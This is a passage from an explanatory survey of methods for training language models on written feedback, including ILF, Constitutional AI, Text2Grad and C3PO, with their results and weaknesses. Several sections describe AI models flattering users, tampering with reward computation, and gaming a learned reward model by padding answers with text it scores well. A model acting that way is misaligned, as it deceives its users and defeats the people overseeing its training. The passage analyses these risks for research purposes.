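| Repairs by the hired programmers | 33% | 68% |
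| Repairs by the model from human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |
| Critiques and repairs by InstructGPT, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| Critiques and repairs by InstructGPT, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

A gain of 10 points from 78 examples is impressive. The 2024 article's abstract reports a rise from 22% to 36%, but 22% was the score after training on the supplied solutions, which had made the model worse at pass@1. The lead over training on human repairs is only 3 points on 100 exercises, and the model had learned to make repairs from human ones. The experiment shows most clearly that training works better on corrected versions of a model's own programs than on unfamiliar solutions to the same exercises. Chen and colleagues found that the supplied solutions included more programs to which the model assigned very low probability, which may be why it learned less from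 them.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote poor critiques. The researchers examined 50 of them. In 14%, InstructGPT found nothing to fix in a faulty program, and 8% were irrelevant, while none of the 50 human critiques had either problem. Human critiques also covered an average of 1.8 faults, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's. But InstructGPT also wrote the repairs in this part of the experiment, so the lower pass rates don't isolate the effect of bad critiques. Its repairs were often correct even when its critiques were wrong.

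The more faults a critique addressed, the less often the repair model produced a working program. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting long critiques and applying the parts one at a time.

### Constitutional AI: criticism from a stated principle

Model-written criticism was already in use by then. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, begins with a stage much like one round of ILF but with no human critic. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The developers instruct it to criticise its answer against a written principle, such as avoiding harmful or unethical content, and to revise the answer accordingly. They repeat this with other principles and fine-tune the model on the revisions.

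Here the developers write a general rule and the model works out what it implies for one output, whereas a learner given a human's critique of one output has to work out the general rule. The written rule remains available for anyone to read. But because no person has looked at the output, the critique can't contain any information about what people want beyond what the rule states and what the model has already learned.

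The second stage of Constitutional AI returns to comparisons. A model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgements help train a reward model, which then provides the reward for reinforcement learning. The written criticism is used earlier, to prepare the model for this stage.

### The safety argument and its critics

The ILF researchers also argued in a 2023 forum post, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, that the method might be safer than RLHF. One reason they gave is that a comment, unlike a comparison, can explain a preference. They also pointed out that reinforcement learning encourages any behaviour that earns a high score, so a model may learn to flatter its users or, in an extreme case, to tamper with the system that computes its reward. In ILF, the model instead learns to imitate outputs revised using people's comments.

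The first of these arguments is stronger than the second. ILF doesn't train a model to maximise a score, but it still uses a score to choose which refinements the model imitates. The version that matched human summaries also used a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 outputs, which brings back some of the optimisation pressure that the researchers hoped to avoid.

One commenter on the post asked whether optimizing hard for the refinement that "best incorporates the feedback" would eventually produce nonsense, as optimizing hard for reward does in RLHF. The experiments can't answer this because they applied very little optimization. By a standard formula, picking the best of N outputs moves a model's output distribution by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.2 bits for the five refinements in the 2023 summary experiment, compared with 4.6 bits for best-of-64.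 The success of the longest refinement is a reason for concern, since it shows that the language model's score already did not closely match people's preferences.

The same commenter expected that the best models of the time could supply the feedback themselves, which would make fine-tuning cheap and almost unlimited. They wondered why GPT-4 still made errors it could probably recognise. Researchers have since trained models specifically as critics. The commenter also objected that a paper on generating accurate code advances a capability with dangerous uses. This is a fair criticism of the code experiment, which measured success only by the number of working programs.

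In another exchange, the researchers accepted a correction to the post's terminology. They had cited work on goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal from a correct training signal, to support a claim about misspecification, in which the signal itself is wrong. The distinction matters for language feedback in general because a clear comment makes the signal more accurate, but the model may still learn the wrong goal from it.

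The researchers acknowledged two further risks. ILF trains a model to predict text that another model wrote, and some researchers worry that a capable model trained this way could end up predicting what a malicious AI would write. ILF also shares a basic limitation with RLHF, which is that people can't usefully criticise work they can't evaluate.

### What the rewrite leaves out

Suppose the reader of the drug trial summary takes part in ILF. The model rewrites the summary so that it opens with the heart damage and leaves out the hospitals. The newspaper article and the new summary are added to the training data without her two-sentence comment. This pair fits the rule she had in mind, but it also fits rules such as "mention the heart whenever possible", "leave out all numbers" and "write shorter summaries". Her comment ruled out some of these, but without it the model has to infer the rule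 from many pairs, as it would from any other collection of good summaries.

The 2024 article describes the final objective as equivalent to supervised learning on the best refinements, which language feedback makes easier to obtain. The feedback improves the examples, and the method records no general preference except through whatever change the examples make to the model's weights.

ILF needs a new critique for every output it refines, whereas a reward model can score any number of new outputs once people have supplied the comparisons. The researchers gave this as a reason why ILF could not yet replace RLHF. It was also unclear whether further rounds of critiques helped. Evaluators compared summaries from a model trained over three rounds, with 100 critiques in each, with those from a model trained on 300 refinements from a single round, and preferred the three-round model's summaries 50.9%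 of the time. Training a new model from scratch on the refinements from all three rounds raised this to 55.6%, perhaps because the model trained in stages had lost some of what it learned in earlier rounds.

Scheurer and colleagues also tried keeping the critiques, by fine-tuning GPT-3 to read a post and a first summary, write a critique, and then write the refinement. This model's summaries beat the human ones only 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for ordinary ILF. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning both tasks and thought a better model or more data might help. Later methods keep the critique by showing it to the model during training instead of requiring the model to write it.

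## Translating comments into rewards with a language model

A language model can translate an open-ended comment into the numbers that reward-based training needs. ILF also uses open-ended comments but produces no reward, and the programs in the object-collecting game and the flight-booking task could only estimate a reward based on a fixed list of features.

The translation may omit where the fault was, which way to change it, why it was a fault, or how serious it was. It may also add guesses by the language model that weren't in the comment.

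### Corrections to a robot

Language models in 2023 could describe how a robot should move but couldn't produce the commands for its joints. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, therefore had GPT-4 set the reward and left the movements to a planning program. The reward has the form

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

where s is the state of the robot and a is its action. Each term r measures how far something is from a target ψ, such as the height of the robot's body from the height the user wants. The function n turns that distance into a penalty, which is smallest when the distance is zero, and w sets how much the penalty counts.

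The researchers wrote the reward terms by hand, and GPT-4 chooses their targets and weights. It first fills in a template to describe the desired motion in words, then writes code that sets the targets and weights to match. The planner simulates the robot and keeps searching for the actions with the highest total reward, so the user sees the result of each instruction immediately.

In one task, the user says, "I want the robot to lift its front right paw in the air," and then, "Lift it even higher." Suppose GPT-4 sets a target height of 10 cm after the first instruction and raises it to 20 cm after the second. If h is the height of the paw in metres, the penalty is at first w · |h − 0.10|, and the planner holds the paw at 10 cm, where the penalty is zero. After the correction, the penalty becomes w · |h − 0.20|. The old pose now has a penalty of 0.10w, so the planner raises the paw.

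The new reward keeps the location and direction of the correction but not its strength, because "even higher" doesn't specify an amount and GPT-4 has to choose one. The test counted any height above the first as a success, so it couldn't show whether the user would have preferred 12 cm or 30 cm. If she had explained that she wanted to inspect the paw, the formula couldn't have represented her reason.

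Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm and hand. It reliably completed 90% of them, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills such as walking and closing the hand. But only two of the 17 tasks included a follow-up instruction, so the figures mostly measure how well GPT-4 translated initial requests. The main evidence on corrections is a demonstration in which a user taught the robot to moonwalk in four instructions.

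Some of what the translator adds is necessary. A person who says "open the drawer" doesn't mention that the hand must first reach the handle. When GPT-4 wrote the reward without first describing the motion, it often omitted this step too and rewarded only an open drawer, so the hand received no reward for approaching the handle.

The system could use only the reward terms that Yu and colleagues had written. Later systems let a language model write the whole reward function. Tayal and colleagues describe one of these, Eureka, in which the model also revises its code after reading summaries of training runs. Writing the whole function frees the model from a fixed list of terms but gives it more room for error. A computer can easily check whether the code runs, but not whether it matches what the user meant.

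### Labels on the places an agent visits

People often find it easier to criticise a result than to specify a goal in advance. For this reason, *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) argues against translating goals into reward code. Its method instead uses a language model to turn criticism into labelled examples, then fits a reward model to the labels.

Their main experiment used a grid of 50 squares, on which an agent took ten steps, each up or to the right. A participant could see a target path that the agent couldn't, and wrote a comment on the agent's latest route. GPT-4o received the comment, the route and the positions of some household objects on the grid. It first classified the comment, for example as an evaluation or an instruction, as the program in the object-collecting game had done. It then listed the squares that the comment referred to, labelling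 each 1 if it seemed to be on the target path and 0 otherwise. For "Go above the clock", it labelled the square above the clock 1.

For each square, the reward model stores two numbers, both starting at 0.5. A label of 1 adds one to the first number, and a label of 0 adds one to the second. The estimated probability that the square is on the path is the first number divided by the sum of both. It starts at 50% and rises to 75% after one positive label and 83% after two. The program then calculates the route with the highest total reward, and the participant comments on that route. Each experiment had four rounds.

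Twenty-six people, mostly university students, gave 772 pieces of feedback. Some chose the better of two routes instead of writing comments. Others wrote only an overall verdict, such as "amazing", which the program converted to a sentiment score for the whole route. Two further baselines used simulated feedback. In one, the agent received the true reward of every square it visited, and in the other, it received only the total for its route.

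The results depended heavily on how people wrote. Participants with no guidance wrote comments like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", although the agent was trying to learn where that path was. Their comments led to about the same average error as comparisons (p = 0.55), and the agent never found the exact path. Other participants received short instructions not to mention the path, the star or earlier attempts, and to refer to numbered steps or pieces of furniture instead. With their comments, the agent made significantly fewer errors than with comparisons (p = 0.002) and found the exact path in 25.5% of experiments, compared with 25.0% for the agent that learned the true reward of every square it visited. The other baselines never found it.

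Comments averaged about 17 words with or without the instructions, so the improvement came from their content rather than their length. With the instructions, participants also did part of the translation themselves by leaving out whatever GPT-4o couldn't connect to a square. This result is useful for designing feedback forms, but it weakens the claim that people can simply say what they think, because without guidance the agent learned no more from a comment than from a choice between two routes.

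After one round, the guided comments worked even better than the true rewards, because a person can recommend squares that the agent hasn't visited, while the true rewards covered only squares on its route. By the fourth round, the true rewards worked slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The labels record location and direction but discard reasons and strength, so "A little too far left" and "horrible" both become 0. The comparison with sentiment scores also provides limited evidence about the 2021 work, because Sumers and colleagues' programs used a comment's wording to work out which features its sentiment applied to. This baseline spread one score over the whole route, and participants were asked to write nothing more specific.

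Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube, where the agent learned more from ten comments than from ten comparisons. One of the researchers wrote the comments, and in the cube test stated in every one that the goal was an orange X. The agent that learned from comments was therefore told the answer, while the other had to infer it from choices. In the robot arm test, translations could also acquire invented details, because when GPT-4o described a position only partly, the program filled in the rest at random from positions the arm had already been in.

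### Marks on the words of an answer

Both of these systems used a language model as a translator, but neither trained one. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on rewards for individual tokens. GPT-4o first wrote critiques of sample answers and quoted the phrases that were good or poor according to each critique. Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to produce both the critiques and the quotations. This reward model evaluated new answers while the policy trained.

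A program gives each token yₜ of an answer a reward δₜ, which is +1 inside a good phrase, −1 inside a poor one and 0 elsewhere. The basic update to the policy is

g = Σₜ δₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the policy writes the token given the prompt x and the preceding tokens, and ∇ log π is the change to the model's weights that makes the token more likely. The policy therefore becomes more likely to write good phrases and less likely to write poor ones.

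In one example, a Reddit user wrote about an unpublished novel. GPT-4o criticized a summary of the post for leaving out a worry that the manuscript might be rejected. It marked "200 page unpublished novel" as good, and "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. If each word is one token, four words receive +1, seven receive −1 and the rest receive 0.

The actual training uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which also gives each token some credit or blame for what comes after it. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the original model and a correction for the expected reward, this advantage is

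Aₜ = δₜ + 0.95 · δₜ₊₁ + 0.95² · δₜ₊₂ + …

with 0.95 as a typical discount. "First time author" therefore gives its own first word an advantage of −(1 + 0.95 + 0.90), or −2.85. A word ten tokens earlier receives −1.71 from the same phrase, although nobody marked it. PPO then maximises the average of

min(ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ)

plus a term that depends on how varied the outputs are. The ratio ρₜ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps this ratio within a narrow band around 1, so that no single update changes the policy too much.

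This summary shows the method's most serious weakness. The critique was about an omission, which has no location in the text, so GPT-4o instead marked phrases that were present. Its instructions allowed this because they counted a phrase as poor if more important content could replace it. But the resulting rewards only train the policy to write less about editors and first-time authors, without training it to write about rejection.

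Comments on the drug trial summary would also vary in how well they translate. "Nobody cares how many hospitals took part" translates well, into −1 for each token of "at 32 hospitals". "You left out why they stopped the trial" is about missing text, so there are no tokens to penalize, and the language model might instead penalize a correct sentence about funding that the reader never mentioned. Most critiques in the 2023 ILF experiment were about coverage, so this problem is probably common for summaries.

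Converting comments into rewards also discards the reasons behind them. In one example, the policy had to write a program that checks whether two strings of brackets could be joined, in either order, to form a balanced string. The reward model's output marked the faulty line and included an explanation that the program had failed to check both orders. Wang and colleagues report that training then fixed the program, while PPO with a single score of −2 did not. But the policy received only the signal that the line was bad, not the explanation, so it had to find the two checks through its own attempts. Methods from 2026 that show the critique to the model during training avoid this loss and provide a signal for every token without a reward model.

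The reward reflects the strength of a criticism only by accident, because every marked token counts the same. A clumsy phrase of six tokens loses 6 points, while a single wrong word that reverses the meaning of a sentence loses 1. Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to nouns and verbs, or to the first tokens of a phrase. Neither version was meant to measure how strongly the critic objected, and both did worse.

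### Results and ablations

Wang and colleagues trained models to summarize the Reddit posts from the 2023 ILF experiment, write programs and answer general questions. The table compares Text2Grad with other ways to train the same models. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches a human one, and AlpacaEval automatically tests how well answers follow instructions. The pass@1 scores are averaged over four sets of programming problems.

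| Training method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Programs (pass@1) | Questions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, with no reward model (DPO) | 0.224 | 61.0% | 32.6 |
| One score per answer (PPO) | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1 |
| Text2Grad, phrases marked without a critique | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

Text2Grad did best on all three tasks, and a further test with a different model family gave similar results. On the summarization task, Text2Grad converged in 22% fewer steps than PPO, though each step took about 10% longer.

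It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the form of the feedback. Text2Grad's reward model learned from GPT-4o's annotations, while PPO's learned from comparisons, so Text2Grad may have benefited partly from GPT-4o's knowledge. That knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because another baseline trained on GPT-4o's labels of each sentence or step as correct or incorrect, and it did slightly worse than ordinary PPO on both summaries and programs.

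In the ablation in the fourth row, GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning about the answer and writing a critique, and performance fell on every task. On programs it fell below the model's score before this training, 61.1%. The policy never sees the critique, so writing it must have helped by improving the marks. ROUGE-L also dropped, to 0.196, when GPT-4o labelled every token separately. About 70% of tokens then received a reward, many of them function words such as "the".

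Almost all of this feedback came from a model. Annotating all three datasets cost $73 in GPT-4o fees, a tiny fraction of what the ILF researchers had paid people for critiques. In one run on summaries, Wang and colleagues used human feedback instead and got a ROUGE-L score of 0.286, compared with 0.291 using GPT-4o feedback. This suggests that the method can use people's comments. But ROUGE-L measures similarity to a reference summary, so it can't show whether the policy learned what those critics wanted.

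### Finding translation errors

Errors that break a formal rule are the easiest to find. Wang and colleagues required every marked phrase to be an exact quotation from the answer and checked this automatically. Between 0.9% and 2.5% of phrases failed, depending on the task. The check would catch an invented quotation, but not a real one that was wrongly blamed, such as "finding a good editor", which does appear in the summary.

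The researchers also asked three people to review 100 examples from each task. The reviewers accepted 94% of the annotations for programs, 86% for summaries and 82% for general questions. Programs probably did best because the researchers gave GPT-4o the test results and error messages before it wrote the critique. A stricter comparison looks at whether the trained reward model marked the same tokens as GPT-4o. When the reward model marked a token as poor, GPT-4o had done the same 84% of the time for programs, 58% for summaries and only 46% for general questions.

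The two sets of figures measure different things. The reviewers judged whether a critique was accurate and justified its marks, and several sets of marks for the same answer could meet that standard. A fluent critique may also make doubtful marks look reasonable. But the policy trains on the marks, and if another competent annotator would have chosen different ones about half the time, many of the individual rewards are close to arbitrary.

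Martín-Urcelay and colleagues could check labels against a known path, and found that only 70.6% were correct even with guided comments. The errors include participants' mistakes as well as translation errors. The researchers then gave the same comments to five language models. Labels that all five produced were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one produced. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning sign even when nobody knows the right answer, and the researchers suggest keeping only labels that a majority of models produce. Comparing models can't reveal errors that they all share, and a comment about an invisible path might well mislead all of them in the same way.

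Their reward model doesn't use this information. It counts every label as a direct observation, so a confident misreading moves the estimate as far as a correct reading. In Bayesian terms, the program models uncertainty about the path but treats the person's meaning as known. Weighting each label by how often such labels are right would be a modest improvement and restore a little of the likelihood function that the translation replaced.

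### Optimising against the translator

A policy trained on a translated reward may also learn to exploit the translator's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, lists reward hacking, overfitting and bias among the disadvantages of training a separate model to provide rewards.

A policy trained with Text2Grad could exploit the reward model by writing long stretches of text that it tends to mark as good. A good phrase earns 1 point per token, and in the summary data these phrases ranged from 2 to 27 tokens. The annotation instructions allowed at most two good phrases per summary, which limits the total, but longer phrases still earn more. The penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this exploitation without preventing it. Wang and colleagues report no test for it. They show that the reward rose smoothly during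 training, but it would also rise if the policy were exploiting the reward model.

The programming results are the best evidence that exploitation was limited, because code can't pass a unit test just by scoring well with the reward model. The summaries' greater similarity to human references is weaker evidence of the same kind. GPT-4 also preferred Text2Grad's summaries to PPO's, but its preferences may resemble those of GPT-4o, which annotated the training data. None of these results shows what would happen under much longer training.

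The robot system had a milder version of the problem. In simulation, the planner found movements that earned a high reward but that real hardware couldn't perform, so Yu and colleagues added a term that favoured steady motion before using a real arm. Nobody giving instructions would think to mention this, so a reward that correctly reflected the user's instructions still left the rest of the planner's behaviour unconstrained.

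A person who watches the optimised behaviour can object to such results. The robot's user sees every movement, and participants in the grid experiment commented on a new route after each update, so a bad label that sent the agent the wrong way could prompt a correction. In Text2Grad, the critics finish before the policy starts to train. Collecting new critiques of the trained policy's answers would be slower and more expensive, but a flaw in the translator is most likely to show in those answers.

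### What remains of the 2023 remark

In 2023, when work such as Yu and colleagues' was only beginning to appear, Casper and colleagues wrote that nobody had applied reward inference from language to large language models. Yu and colleagues' system and the grid experiment don't quite fill that gap, because they use a language model to translate comments into rewards for a robot or a simple agent. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues leave the training of language models to future work, and give "too formal" as an example of a comment that could be used. Text2Grad does fill the gap in practice by training language models on rewards derived from written critiques, and it outperforms several standard methods.

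Text2Grad may not solve the inverse learning problem that Casper and colleagues described. Its reward model learns to predict which phrases GPT-4o would quote after criticising an answer. It doesn't estimate a particular reader's preferences or account for what else she might have said. If two readers wrote the same sentence about hospitals, one because she dislikes figures and the other because the summary was too long, the model would mark the same three words for both.

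## Keeping a comment within its scope: the C3PO method of 2024

A user tells an assistant, "Be more concise when emailing my boss Jared," and then asks it for a letter to a friend. If the letter is also shorter, the assistant has overgeneralised, because her comment covered only emails to Jared. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, found that the usual ways of teaching a language model from such comments often cause overgeneralisation. They proposed a training method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), to reduce it. Unlike the comments in ILF, which each concerned one output, these comments are standing instructions for a whole class of requests.

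One of their comments asked for a question-and-answer format in brochures for a healthcare clinic. They then asked for a discussion of how to develop a chatbot that helps patients choose health insurance, which is related but isn't a brochure. The original model listed the steps. With the comment in its prompt, it still listed steps but added a section about question-and-answer brochures supposedly made for the clinic. A model fine-tuned on answers that followed the comment wrote the entire discussion as questions and answers.

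### Why corrected examples don't reveal the scope

Suppose the user had written only "Be more concise" after reading an email to Jared. She could mean this email, every email to Jared, all her work emails or everything the assistant writes. As with ILF's refinements, the corrected email fits all of these readings, so inferring the scope is part of the inverse problem.

She gives the learner useful evidence by naming Jared, since someone who wanted everything shorter would have had no reason to mention him. But even an explicit scope can leave some cases unclear. One comment in the paper's collection is "When answering questions related to weather, remember that I live in Alaska." A question about the weather in Rome is related to weather, but the user presumably wouldn't want Alaska in the answer.

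### Three sets of prompts

C3PO turns one comment into training data. In one example, the comment is an instruction to answer specific Python questions with code alone. GPT-4 first lists categories slightly broader than the comment's topic, such as data structures in various languages. For each category, it writes in-scope prompts, which the comment applies to ("Write a basic Queue class in Python"), and near-scope prompts, which are similar but fall outside the comment's scope ("Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"). Out-of-scope prompts, which are unrelated to the comment ("When did the Haitian revolution begin?"), come from a public dataset. The near-scope and out-of-scope sets each contain 960 prompts per comment.

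Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model to be trained, first answers all the prompts without seeing the comment. For each in-scope prompt, it then receives the comment and revises its answer. The original and revised answers form a preference pair, and the method always treats the revision as better. For out-of-scope prompts, the original answer becomes the training target, because the model's behaviour there shouldn't change.

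### The loss

The training minimises

L_C3PO = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope)

The first term teaches the model to follow the comment. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model:

L_DPO = −E log σ( β · [ log (π_θ(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π_θ(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is a prompt, y⁺ the revised answer, y⁻ the original answer, π₀ the model before training and π_θ the model during training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley-Terry formula again, and an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π_θ to its probability under π₀. At the start of training, both answers' ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the revision ten times as likely and the original a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49 with β at 0.1.

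The other two terms use the same supervised loss as ILF, L_SFT = −E log π_θ(y|x), with the original model's own answers as the targets. Stephan and colleagues found that both terms were necessary. They set λ₁ to 0.2, and found that raising λ₂ above 0.1 greatly reduced adherence to the comment and did little more to prevent overgeneralisation.

They also derived the policy that the first term would produce if training reached its optimum. If π⁺ is the model that revises answers with the comment in view, then

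π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [π⁺(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]^(1/β)

With β at 1, the optimal policy is the same as π⁺, but the experiments used 0.1, which exaggerates the difference between the original model and the revising model. Suppose the original model writes a short email 30% of the time and the revising model does so 60% of the time. The optimal policy would then write a short one more than 99.99% of the time. A single pass through the training data may not move the model that far. Still, the strength of the change depends partly on β, which is unrelated to how strongly the user felt.

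### Results for 100 comments

Stephan and colleagues wrote 50 comments and had GPT-4 write another 50. For 14 of the 100, a simple rule could check whether an answer complied, for example by looking for a required word. On these, the trained model's answer scored 1 if it followed the comment and the original model's answer didn't, −1 in the reverse case and 0 otherwise. For the other 86, GPT-4 compared the two answers on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to the same range.

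Adherence is the average score on in-scope prompts. Unwanted change is the average absolute score on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts. The combined score is the average of adherence and (1 − unwanted change).

One baseline is prompting, which adds the comment to every request with an instruction to apply it only where relevant. Another is supervised context distillation. Generally, a model first answers prompts that include extra text, such as a rule, and is then fine-tuned to give the same answers without that text. Here the fine-tuning targets were the revised answers to the in-scope prompts.

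| Method | Adherence | Unwanted change | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.59 |
| Prompting, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation, plus original answers outside the scope | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.62 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

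A table in *RLVF* shows that C3PO reduced unwanted change by 70% and adherence by 17% compared with prompting. The abstract reports a smaller reduction in overgeneralisation, 30%, and describes adherence as comparable to prompting, which understates the drop.

C3PO did better than plain context distillation on both measures, but the comparison with its two partial versions is more informative. DPO without the original answers changed behaviour outside the scope as much as prompting did, so those answers are essential. But adding them to context distillation left adherence at only 0.367, so the preference pairs matter too.

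The combined score makes the differences hard to judge. A model that ignored every comment would score about 0.5, so prompting gained less than 0.1 over that baseline and C3PO about 0.2. The equal weighting also suits broad comments better than narrow ones. If only five of the user's next hundred requests are emails to Jared, unwanted changes to the other 95 will matter more to her than the score reflects.

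Unwanted change also measures only the behaviour that the comment describes, so it wouldn't detect if training on a comment about brevity made the model less accurate about history. Quality can also suffer within the comment's scope. In the clinic example, C3PO's brochure used the right format but gave nearly the same answer to two different questions.

Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter way to preserve behaviour outside the comment's scope. Instead of just training the model on sampled answers, they trained it to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. Adherence to the comment within its scope fell substantially, which suggests that the model needs some freedom to change elsewhere.

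### Learning several comments

C3PO trains a small add-on to the model for each comment. To combine two comments, the researchers added the weights of their add-ons. Across ten pairs, adherence hardly fell and unwanted change stayed the same. This is promising because a prompt grows longer and takes more compute with every comment, and the model has a harder time identifying which ones apply. But each new comment needs its own generated dataset and training run, and a test of pairs shows little about how well the method would combine fifty comments, or two that conflict.

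### Who decides the scope

GPT-4 writes the prompts that define where a user's comment applies, and the user never sees them. The instructions given to GPT-4 include the topic separately, as in "texting my boss Jared", so it doesn't have to extract the scope from the comment at this step. For the machine-written comments, GPT-4 first chose an effect and a domain, then combined them into a sentence. Most of the human-written comments also name their domain. The experiments therefore mainly test whether a model can respect a stated scope.

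GPT-4 also wrote the in-scope and near-scope test prompts, in the same categories as the training prompts, and judged most of the answers. If it treats text messages to Jared as outside the scope of a comment about emails to him, the trained model will learn that boundary and score well for respecting it, even if the user wanted short texts too. The method uses a single guess about the scope and doesn't record how uncertain that guess is.

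Ordinary complaints are less specific. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of feedback to conversational assistants, found that users often gave too little detail for the assistant to act on, and one participant said it was hard to explain why a response was wrong. The remark about hospitals in the drug trial example doesn't specify a domain, so someone would have to choose one before using C3PO.

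### Scope in newer models

Researchers have since tested much stronger models on a related problem, in which an assistant must decide when to use the user preferences stored in its memory. These tests put the preferences in the model's prompt, so they extend C3PO's prompting baseline and don't evaluate C3PO itself.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models preferences such as a humorous tone or a nickname, then asked for formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers. Human annotators had labelled which preferences suited each message. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the unsuitable preferences, and GPT-5.2, which best separated suitable from unsuitable ones, still applied 41%. One loan application began, "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Every model could recall all the preferences, so forgetting did not cause these errors. Turning on step-by-step reasoning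 made the tested models apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable.

An instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misapplication from 86% to 13%, while its rate of correct application fell only from 89% to 85%. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's misapplication rate to 22%. This is a better trade-off than C3PO's 7-billion-parameter model achieved by reasoning about relevance, though the tasks differ and Yoon and colleagues excluded cases on which people might disagree.

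Scope is harder to judge when it depends on circumstances. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 pairs of situations with the same preference and request, where the preference should guide only one of the two answers. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. The models did better when choosing from four prepared replies, getting 24% to 66% of the pairs right. A stricter prompt raised the share of pairs GPT-6 Astra got right with its own answers from 18% to 27%, a much smaller improvement than Gemini 3 Pro's in the formal messages.

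Some of these failures are debatable. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for coffee from a self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but a user that particular about coffee might have welcomed the advice. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and another model judged the answers, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models about what the user would want.

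*OP-Bench* (2026) offers a partial explanation for this kind of error. In its tests, memory systems retrieved irrelevant preferences, and the models attended considerably more to the retrieved text than to the user's question, even after adjustment for length.

### Deciding which corrections should last

A single comment may also mix a lasting preference with a correction that matters only once. A reader might write, "Put the main finding first, and the trial ended in March, not May." Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Keep*, train a model to split such feedback into separate rules and predict which ones to keep for future requests. Their system, SkillGrain, earns part of its reward for leaving out one-off details. That part is

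r = 2^(−n)

where n is the number of one-off details the model has wrongly kept, so each mistake halves it. A separate signal rewards the model for each correct decision to keep or discard a rule.

On three small models, SkillGrain beat the strongest alternative by a modest 1.1 to 1.6 points on average across five writing tasks. The feedback was simulated: a program selected which corrections should last, and a language model then put them into words, so SkillGrain learned to recover the program's selections. SkillGrain also determines only whether to keep a rule, and a lasting preference about emails to Jared must still be limited to those emails.

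In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found 142 cases of real users correcting coding assistants in 32 long transcripts. From these they built 19 new tasks, with 29 checks on whether an assistant followed the user's earlier corrections. On average, six models passed 32% of the checks without any rules, 55% with all the rules in the prompt and 54% with only the relevant ones. They passed 70% when the rules came with explicit conditions and a program checked the assistant's work against them. The test doesn't separate the effect of the conditions from that of the checking. It also measures only whether assistants followed corrections that did apply, not how often they applied one where they shouldn't.

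These corrections came from real users, but the researchers decided what each one required in the new tasks, and the users didn't confirm those decisions. TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built on these findings, handles this uncertainty more cautiously than C3PO. It bases each rule on the user's own words and leaves the rule inactive if its scope remains unclear. The user may then have to repeat the correction, but the system won't apply a wrong guess to all her later work.

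## Training a model on what it would do after reading the feedback

C3PO, ILF and Text2Grad replace a comment with something else, such as a better answer, before training. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 instead give the model the feedback during training and train it on what it does in response. None of these three needs a reward model to turn the text into numbers.

All three compete with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used way to train a model by reward. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives a reward, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

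Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

Some versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, if two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, so it discourages the correct lines of a failed program as much as the faulty one. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

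### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a feedback-conditional policy, a model that is given a request and a piece of feedback and learns to write an answer that would receive that feedback. After training, a user puts praise in the prompt and gets the kind of answer that would receive that praise.

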